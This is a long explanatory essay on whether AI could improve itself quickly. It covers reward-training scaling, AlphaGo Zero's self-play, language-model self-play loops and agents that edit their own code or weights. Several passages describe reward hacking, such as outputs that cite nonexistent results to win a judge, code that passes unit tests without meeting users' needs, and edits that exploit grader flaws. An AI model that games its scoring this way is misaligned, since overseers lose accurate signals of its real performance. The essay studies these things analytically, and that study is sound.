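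Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take a million times more reward training, and he expected that developers could cheaply scale up reward training by only another factor of 10 or 100. Developers have released stronger models since then, but they haven't published enough to show how much of the improvement came from extra reward training, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

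### Does the line continue or bend?

Later studies have measured the curve more carefully, although none of them repeats Ord's comparison with answer-time computing. The largest is Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

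R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computing used, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of the paper's fits, B was about 2. With that value, training reaches 90% of its total gain when C is three times C_mid and 99% when C is ten times C_mid.

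Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run that lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours. The second half closely followed the extrapolation.

The ceiling applies only to one training recipe and one model, and both can change. If they couldn't, it would be a bigger obstacle to a fast takeoff than Ord's line, since no amount of extra computing gets past it. In one comparison, calculating the model's final scores more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer attempts also raised it. A larger model beat the smaller one's result with a sixth of the reward-training computing. Many other popular adjustments only helped training reach much the same ceiling sooner.

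The middle of an S-curve is often hard to tell from a straight line. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to their first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing used. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Microsoft AI reports steady gains each time computing was multiplied by the same factor, over thousands of steps, starting from a base model that had never trained on reasoning examples. Meta reports the same straight-line pattern for Muse Spark. These two companies' runs hadn't reached an obvious ceiling, but neither result shows that the line continues indefinitely.

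The pattern also appears outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. In one game, Craftax, each tenfold increase in computing added about 224 points, enough for an agent to win on roughly 78% of levels against one trained with a tenth of the computing. They also found that the best model size fell as computing rose during one stretch of training, and they argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

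Shen and colleagues found a more encouraging result than Ord for someone deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing. In their chess experiments, the best share for reward training grew with total computing, from 5% to 32% for one small model. When they extrapolated to other model sizes, the best share was between about 20% and 28%. Text training was the better use of computing at first, but its gains also diminished. These models were tiny by current standards and only played chess, so the percentages may not apply to a large language model.

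### Getting more from each episode

Developers can replace the single verdict per episode with more informative feedback. If a checker marks each of the three calculations in 17 × 24, an attempt can provide up to 3 bits of information instead of 1. An attempt that correctly calculates 17 × 20 but gets 17 × 4 wrong would earn credit for the first step, so training wouldn't need many failed attempts to identify the error. With a useful check on every token, the maximum information per attempt would grow with the attempt's length, and most of Ord's gap would disappear.

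Useful checks are hard to get. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off. Rewards based only on outcomes take little computing but give a weak signal. Rules that check intermediate steps give more frequent feedback, while using a model to judge each step takes extra computing. A judge can also make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to score well with the judge without reasoning any better.

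A simpler option is to give partial scores, so that a program that passes seven of ten unit tests could earn 0.7 instead of zero. Ord accepts that this gives more than 1 bit, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. Search can also provide a richer signal. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from the probabilities its search assigned to moves as well as from who won.

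Successful attempts can serve as training text that gives the next model a dense signal. Microsoft AI used rewards to train three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on text the specialists had written, and that model got a signal from every token. In a self-improvement loop, only the first model to find a solution therefore needs the large amount of computing that discovery takes. Its successors can learn the solution from text with much less.

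### What this means for the speed of a takeoff

Reward training on its own, with a fixed recipe and base model, seems to need too much computing to produce a fast takeoff. On the o1 and o3 chart, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 16 percentage points. A developer whose computing power doubles every year would need more than three years for each tenfold increase. If the gains follow an S-curve, further increases would eventually add almost nothing.

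Reward training teaches less for a given amount of computing when research tasks are long. If the only feedback on a new training method is whether a month-long run did better, each run yields at most 1 bit. A thousand parallel runs would yield up to a thousand bits a month but need a thousand times the computing.

Smaller experiments give quicker answers but can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better with little computing end up worse with a lot. Fitting a curve to the early part of each run helps identify these methods, but the researchers' comparisons still took up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

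A self-improving system could also change the recipe. The precision change that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 was a small software edit, and a better base model makes every later hour of reward training more productive. Ord's calculations put no limit on gains like these. How fast they could come depends on how many such changes are left to find and how many training runs it takes to find each one.

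## Why did self-play succeed in board games, and does it work for language models?

In 2017, DeepMind used reward training with a fixed recipe to take a program called AlphaGo Zero from random moves to far superhuman play in the board game Go within three days, although this kind of training looks too slow to produce a fast takeoff. The program learned by self-play, in which a system produces its own opponents or problems. Researchers have since built similar training loops for language models, but most improve the model for a few rounds and then stall or make it worse, largely because most other subjects lack features that Go has.

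### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) starts with a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's weights are random at first, so its initial output is useless.

A search then improves on the network's suggestions. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play. The search favours moves that have led to promising positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search uses that estimate to update the value of every move along the line. The more simulations begin with a move, the higher its final probability. For example, if the network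 gave a move only 5%, but the positions after it kept looking good and so 800 of the 1,600 simulations began with it, the search would give that move 50%.

The program plays both sides of a whole game this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, πₐ is the search's probability and pₐ is the network's. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) In the example, training pushes the network's 5% towards 50%. The better network makes the next search stronger, because it steers the simulations towards better moves and evaluates positions more accurately. The program repeats this cycle of searching and training the network on the results.

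In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, so even after 40 days it hadn't learned most of what search added.

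Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a slightly more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two. These times are short partly because 5,000 chips generated games in parallel. One chip would need more than two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so the shogi network had no training in chess.

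AlphaGo Zero's progress was partly self-reinforcing, since a better network produced better training data. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each round as a small improvement that made the next round's games more useful. But the learning algorithm never changed, and skill at Go did not help improve it. Progress also levelled off. The smaller network went from random play to beyond AlphaGo Lee's level in 36 hours, while the larger one was about 1,450 Elo points above that level after 40 days of training.

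Human researchers also made large gains by changing the network's design. In tests on a fixed set of self-play games, a newer kind of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. A recursively self-improving system would have to find changes like these itself.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge, spread across many people and companies, would keep any one project from pulling far ahead. Yet a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simpler design than before. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being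 far out of professionals' reach, without self-improvement in his sense.

Hanson agreed that AI often progresses quickly in narrow domains. He asked whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so he thought one new tool was little evidence either way.

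Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted different evidence. Hanson said the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, so a simple system with wide-ranging ability would count against him. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, his view could also change if single innovations greatly improved a system's performance, or if human brains had important architectural differences from those of other primates. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, but replied that Hanson's side now had to assume that the real world holds vital facts that even a very fast AI would learn slowly. He asked people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. By the same reasoning, an AI that mastered games in days but needed decades for everything else would have counted against Yudkowsky.

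Language models have since provided some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a later comment on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's (2017) essay, noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 similarly beat many specialised programs with a simple design and large amounts of computing. But those models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. I think Hanson was right that a board game shows little about general ability. AlphaGo Zero's result does refute the idea that a system needs human examples to become superhuman, at least where it has a perfect way to practise.

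### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of strategy, but its designers gave it the exact rules of Go, so its search could work out the position after any sequence of moves without playing them. They also gave it a scoring rule that always produces a winner. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Each side therefore had a roughly even chance of winning, which is when a win-or-lose result carries the most information.

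Language models have some of these advantages in mathematics and programming, but few of them elsewhere.

| What Go supplied | Formal proofs | Computer programs | Essays, plans and research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Almost free practice | Yes | Usually | Writing one is cheap, but testing it often isn't |
| An unarguable result | Yes | Only as good as the tests | No |
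| A well-matched opponent | Not automatically | Not automatically | Not automatically |

Language models can also imitate AlphaGo Zero's search by sampling many solutions to a problem and learning from the ones a checker accepts. Without a checker, they have nothing as reliable to learn from.

Even with a good checker, it can be hard to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty (the last row of the table). A Go opponent can make the game harder only by playing better, but a problem-setter can also make its problems harder by making them ambiguous or impossible.

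The forum essay *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that talking to itself would make a language model drift further from humans. Isolated groups of people develop dialects, and people who talk only to those with similar opinions become more extreme. Chess players don't drift like this because losing games exposes bad ideas. The analogy is loose, but self-talk does lack a similar way to expose bad ideas.

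Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, generalises this to closed systems, meaning those that receive nothing from outside. Such a system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and stays in line with what an outside observer wants, its experience covers everything that observer cares about, and it has enough capacity and computing power. Good feedback isn't enough without coverage, because even a judge that would always prefer the right behaviour can't reward it until the system tries it.

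Schaul's example is a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It earns a point for each new proof that Lean accepts and builds a library of smaller results that it can reuse, until the library eventually includes a proof of the hypothesis. As Schaul notes, the example avoids most of the feedback problem because Lean can check every proof.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

By 2025 several research groups were training language models on problems that the models wrote themselves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these efforts to Go because it has an exact checker. One model both proposes programming exercises and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results by running the code.

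Each exercise has a program, an input and an output. The program might double every number in a list and reverse the order, which turns the input [1, 2, 3] into the output [6, 4, 2]. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write the program from examples. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so it gets 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that the solver gets right seven times.

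Across mathematics and coding benchmarks, models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights that had specialised in code gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The system averaged 1.8 points more than the previous best models trained with rewards directly from a base model, even though some of those had practised on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. The 7-billion-weight model also gained 15.2 points in mathematics, which it hadn't practised. Since exercises about short programs contain little mathematics to learn, I suspect much of this gain came from eliciting abilities the model already had. Zhao and colleagues describe the training as using no external data, which is true of the self-play loop but not of the base model's earlier training.

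R-Zero doesn't use an interpreter. Its Challenger writes mathematics problems, and its Solver's most frequent answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers agree, which is an attempt to recreate the even matches of self-play in Go. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base in *Questioning the Questions*. The model's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten.

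Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check samples of the problems. In round one, 76.5% were valid, but by round five only 39.5% were. The rest had flaws such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. R-Zero made this worse by training only on problems where between 30% and 80% of the Solver's answers agreed. This filter is meant to select problems of moderate difficulty, but it can also let through problems that make no sense, because the Solver gives conflicting answers to those too. Only 27.6% of the round-five problems that passed the filter were valid.

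To test whether the invalid problems did harm, the researchers trained the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both versions included the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model scored 46.5 after training on the flawed version, hardly better than with no training, and 49.9 after training on the repaired one. This is good evidence that invalid problems caused part of the decline.

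The problems had also become repetitive. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares wording rather than meaning, so it split the most common type into 22 separate groups and barely penalised that type.

Li and colleagues then built a repaired loop, R-Quest. They first trained the Solver to label flawed problems "INVALID". They also had a frozen copy of the base model compare each new problem with eight others and reject it if any of them was the same type. If 10% of the other problems are of that type, the new one has about a 43% chance of passing (0.9⁸), but at 30% the chance is about 6%. R-Quest didn't collapse and had its best score, 51.9, in round ten.

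This shows that collapse is avoidable, but the loop didn't keep accelerating or even improving steadily. R-Quest reached 51.6 within the first five rounds and gained only about 0.3 points in the next five. The loop also needed help from a stronger model to get started, GPT-5.6-Sol, which labelled the examples that taught the Solver to spot invalid problems.

Other loops improved for different lengths of time. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the models peaked within about 50 training steps of the first round, and rounds after the second brought little or no gain. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a loop for models that process images as well as text, average accuracy was still rising in round five, but five rounds are too few to show whether it would have levelled off later.

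### Why the loops stall

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that however much data a self-play loop produces, the model improves only if each round's data contains new structure it can learn. Exercises that are too easy contain patterns the model already knows, and those that are too hard look like noise to it. The paper measures learnable structure with epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

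Liu and colleagues tested the idea with the three kinds of exercise from Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote exercises with more learnable structure, and exercises in writing a program from examples had much more of it than those in predicting an input or an output. Larger solvers extracted more structure up to a certain size, then less. The researchers attribute the decline to larger models memorising the data. Over many rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable structure fluctuated instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the proposer kept writing the same few kinds of problem. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar drift towards programs that simply return their input.

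The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Learnable structure fluctuated while the solver got worse, which doesn't show that one caused the other, and the paper describes its experiments as small and diagnostic. Some learnable structure is also useless for any task people care about. The test with repaired problems is stronger evidence about cause, but it covers only one way a loop can fail.

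Liu and colleagues propose three remedies, which the experiments don't test. The proposer and checker should improve along with the solver, the model should get more weights or thinking time as the data becomes richer, and the system should look for outside information that matches its current weaknesses. If Liu and colleagues are right, a loop that keeps improving will need more and more computing power and a steady supply of outside information. That would make it much less like AlphaGo Zero, which trained for three days using only games against itself.

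### When there is no exact checker

Many tasks, including much of AI research, have no proof checker or interpreter. A training loop can still work if judging answers is easier than producing them. Suppose a model answers 30 out of 100 questions correctly, and a judge correctly identifies 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge passes 24 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so 63% of the answers it passes are right. Training on all the answers it passes could double the model's accuracy.

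A second round of filtering may not raise accuracy further. The 14 wrong answers that passed are ones this judge mistakes for correct. If the model learns to reproduce the answers that passed, and the judge repeats its mistakes, every answer will pass next time and accuracy will stay at 63%. The gap between judging answers and producing them also varies by subject. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is large in mathematics and very small in grammar correction, and that judging may be the harder part in some healthcare tasks.

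Stronger optimisation can even make the answers worse. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains a trick, such as an impressive reference to a result that doesn't exist, and the judge gives it top marks. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of ten attempts, it will pick the trick about 1% of the time. With a thousand attempts it will pick it 63% of the time, and with ten thousand almost always. Selecting from more attempts improves quality at first, but then quality falls while the score keeps rising. Reward training has the same effect, because it makes whatever scores highly more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can also happen with automatic checkers, for example when a program passes its unit tests without doing what its users need.

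Schaul explains that a closed loop can't fix this by itself because reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that scores badly but not the scoring itself. He thought in 2024 that no existing way of training language models supplied good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting text is a reliable signal, but it differs from what users want and can't take a model beyond its data. Human ratings reflect what people want but come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those ratings can work inside the loop, but the system being trained can learn to exploit it.

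He proposes solving this by training on many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and scoring. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for language as a whole. A separate judge would choose which games are worth playing, and could wait to see their effects before deciding. This makes judging easier because nobody has to assess every answer, but the loop still depends on accurate judgments of what people want.

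Some loops improve using only the model's own judgement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The model writes a plan for dividing a task among copies of itself, including what each copy must report back. The copies carry out the plan, and the model compares the result with its best so far and revises the plan. Once it has found a good plan, it makes 18 attempts at the task, ranks them, and trains on up to 15 of the best. The researchers remove the plan from the training examples, so the model learns to organise the work without instructions. AlphaGo Zero also alternated between improving and distilling, but it relied on the rules of Go where this method relies on the model's own judgement.

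After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four research benchmarks. Part of this gain came from shorter answers. On DSBench, one of the four, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so the model must have used at least 15% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its score fell from 37.3 to 35.2.

The model also got better at improving itself, although it had trained only on doing the tasks. When the original model followed plans written by the once-trained model, its work beat the work it produced from its own plans in 64% of comparisons. Over the two cycles, the trained model's agreement with two stronger models about which work was better rose from 73% to 93%, though all three could miss the same flaws. The second cycle also produced a larger gain than the first on three tasks held back from training. Recursive self-improvement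 should produce this pattern, but two cycles and three tasks are far too few to show that it would continue, and R-Zero also appeared to be working well after two rounds.

When Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead of the original model to both write and judge the plans, the loop found successful plans much sooner. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less, so judging was not the main bottleneck. The original model still found successful plans for 11 of the 12 tasks on its own, but it needed more attempts.

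## What happens when an AI system rewrites its own code or weights?

Self-play leaves the training procedure as people wrote it, but an AI system could also edit its own code or weights directly. Several research groups have built systems that do this, and most of these systems got better at their tasks. It is much less clear whether they got better at editing themselves, which recursive self-improvement requires.

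### A machine that waits for proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The search works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its entire initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. The utility is usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search produces pairs, each made of a possible rewrite and a possible proof, until one of the proofs establishes that:

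u(rewrite now) > u(carry on unchanged)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof search.

If the machine doesn't rewrite itself now, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. The proof therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. It also accounts for later self-modifications, because a rewrite that made the machine worse at improving itself would reduce its future reward.

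This is a strong guarantee, but the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a few good rewrites would be out of reach even with unlimited time. The time needed is a bigger problem. Schmidhuber's initial search tries proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. In a language with ten instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program takes a second to write the proof, the whole search could take more than 200 times the age of the universe. Some proofs would be much easier to find. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search, which clearly justifies the moment it takes to install.

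A faster proof search wouldn't be enough for today's AI agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. AI can now prove famous conjectures, but a proof needs premises, and nobody has axioms from which it follows that a model with billions of weights will fix more bugs with a different tool, so in practice someone has to test it.

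Later systems therefore replace proof with testing. They make an edit, run the new version on a set of tasks, and use the score to decide what to build on. This makes self-modification practical but gives up the guarantee. A test covers only the tasks in it, an edit can raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and scores depend partly on luck. If a system tries 99 edits that make no difference, and chance typically moves a score by two points, the best of the 99 will still look about five points better than the original.

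### Agents that edit their own code

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent called SICA that could edit all of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and helper agents. It couldn't change the weights of the language models it called, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the formula that rated each version:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

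The formula caps the cost of a problem at $10 and the time at 300 seconds, and a version that runs out of time gets half the utility it would otherwise get. Speed and cost affect the result heavily, since a version that gave up immediately at no cost would get a utility of 0.5. In each round, the best version so far looks through the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the next version.

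SICA's success rate on 50 software repair tasks rose from 17% to as much as 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model fees. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people have removed the unsolvable tasks. The rate fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction, which explains some of these swings but not the overall gain.

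SICA made edits that a sensible programmer would make. At first it could change a file only by overwriting it entirely, so it wrote tools that change just the relevant lines. Later it added a tool that finds where the code defines a given name. Because each problem had a five-minute limit, much of the early gain came from working faster and more cheaply.

SICA gained little on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science by itself, while the whole agent started at an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning. They also struggled to get the agent to propose good new ideas, because its first few ideas strongly influenced later ones.

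The Darwin Gödel Machine also edits its own code repository while its language model stays fixed. SICA always builds on its best version, but this system keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a very good one several edits later. It picks the next parent from this archive, favouring versions with high scores and few children. People wrote the rules for running the archive and choosing parents, and the system can't change them.

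After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%, and 30.7% of tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, up from 14.2%. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the published comparisons, which show that the system reached only 23% on SWE-bench without the archive. They also show how much depends on details, since two versions were both meant to edit files more precisely, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The gains carried over better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent selected on Polyglot, while the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

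Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that a version with a higher coding score would also be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that a version's score was a poor guide to whether it was worth building on. For each version in a finished search, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score any of its descendants achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27.

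Their own system rates a version by the combined results of that version and all its descendants. Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its three descendants pass 4, 5 and 3, while version B passes 5 and its descendants pass 6, 7 and 6. A has the higher score, but A and its descendants have passed 18 of 40 tasks and B and its descendants have passed 24, so the system will usually build on B. This rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can edit their code but not the weights or the search rules.

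In a direct comparison, all three systems started at 40% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and had a budget of 800 test attempts. The Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through, 50%. The gap between the first two is only two tasks, so it means little. The difference in computing is more convincing, since the Huxley–Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley–Gödel Machine improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, its starting version 34.8% and a leading human-designed agent using the same model 39.6%.

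*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by putting the part that does tasks and the part that writes modifications in a single program, all of which the system can edit. The system can then work directly on how it improves itself, without relying on coding skill to carry over to self-modification.

### Eight days of unattended research

AIDE², an agent from the company Weco, does work that is closer to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two levels. An inner agent gets a piece of code, such as a script that trains a model, and tries to raise the code's score within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent.

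The outer agent can change how the inner agent chooses which attempt to build on, what it remembers, and which solution it submits. The language models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule that the highest grade wins all stay fixed. The inner agent sees public scores while it works, but its grade comes from private data it never sees, so it is harder to win by exploiting the score.

AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two more complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the first run's seven may have been partly luck. On four benchmarks that had no influence on the selection, the final agent matched or beat the production agent. One of these, on weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

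The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, and most of its prompts contained the full history of the run. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

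The agent acquired a rule for avoiding solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule over the test runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. They find the evolved agents hard to interpret and don't know which parts produce the gains.

### Can a model edit its own weights?

Code is easier to edit than weights because its parts have names and definite jobs. A trained network's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, each of which can affect many kinds of behaviour. No programmer can look at a weight and see what it is for, and a change meant to improve arithmetic might damage grammar. According to this objection, useful changes to weights have to come from training, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error.

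One way around the problem is for the model to write its own training material and let a training program change the weights. SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), works this way. The model influences what it learns, but Fan, He and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) that even edits a model writes itself reach the weights through ordinary training. SEAL therefore avoids the objection without refuting it.

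Fan and colleagues blocked training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and change its weights. In each session it could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems or to examine its internal activity. It couldn't edit the parts that take in tokens or produce the final scores, and it couldn't simply multiply a whole matrix by a constant.

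The model's main fault was that it often didn't stop. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, although 96% of those it finished were correct. In one session it compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, found a direction u that separated them, and slightly weakened that direction in the two output matrices of layer 8:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

W is a matrix of weights. If W's output were (3, 4) and u pointed along the first coordinate, the edit would change the output to (2.85, 4). The edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

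The researchers then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit on practice problems the model couldn't otherwise use. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit, from the eighth session, added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. It raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space.

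This shows that a model can usefully edit its own weights. It doesn't show that a model can give itself new abilities this way, since most of the gain seems to come from finishing answers that the model could already work out. The eight sessions were also closer to separate attempts than to a chain of improvements. Each one started from the original weights, so the eighth edit, which happened to be the best, didn't build on the earlier ones, and an edited model never edited itself.

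In a second experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced accuracy from 58.5% to zero. They then told an intact copy of the model only that some of the values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical one in its matrix, and limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33%, but would have reached 55% if the model had changed only the matrix it had identified. The repair also worked on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text.

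The damage was unusually easy to find, because the noise was 200 times as strong as the normal variation in the weights. An ordinary weakness, such as poor judgement about which experiment to run, would be harder to find.

Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks.

| Weights | Editing itself | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved no problems after its edits, then withdrew them | Stayed at 0% |
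| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33% |

The models with 4 and 9 billion weights mostly added random noise to themselves, and kept trying similar changes after tests showed they did harm. The largest model measured its internal activity first and dropped edits that failed. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to find helpful edits emerges with scale, but they tested a single family of models, with only one or two comparable sessions for each size. When the largest model had the same token limit as the others, it didn't find a helpful edit either, and it recognised this and withdrew. Its successful session used a lower limit, which left time for more tests.

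If the pattern holds, larger models should be better at editing themselves, and the leading companies have much stronger models than this one. The experiment also suggests that models would need skill at designing and interpreting tests as much as any special insight into their own weights.

### Does the descendant make better edits?

All these systems improved at their tasks, but the correlations in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* show that such gains only weakly predict how much further a system can improve. Researchers could test this more directly by giving an ancestor and its edited descendant the same system to edit and the same budget, repeating the experiment several times, and comparing the results on new tasks. If the descendant produces better systems, or equally good ones using less of the budget, then its gains have also made it better at improving systems.

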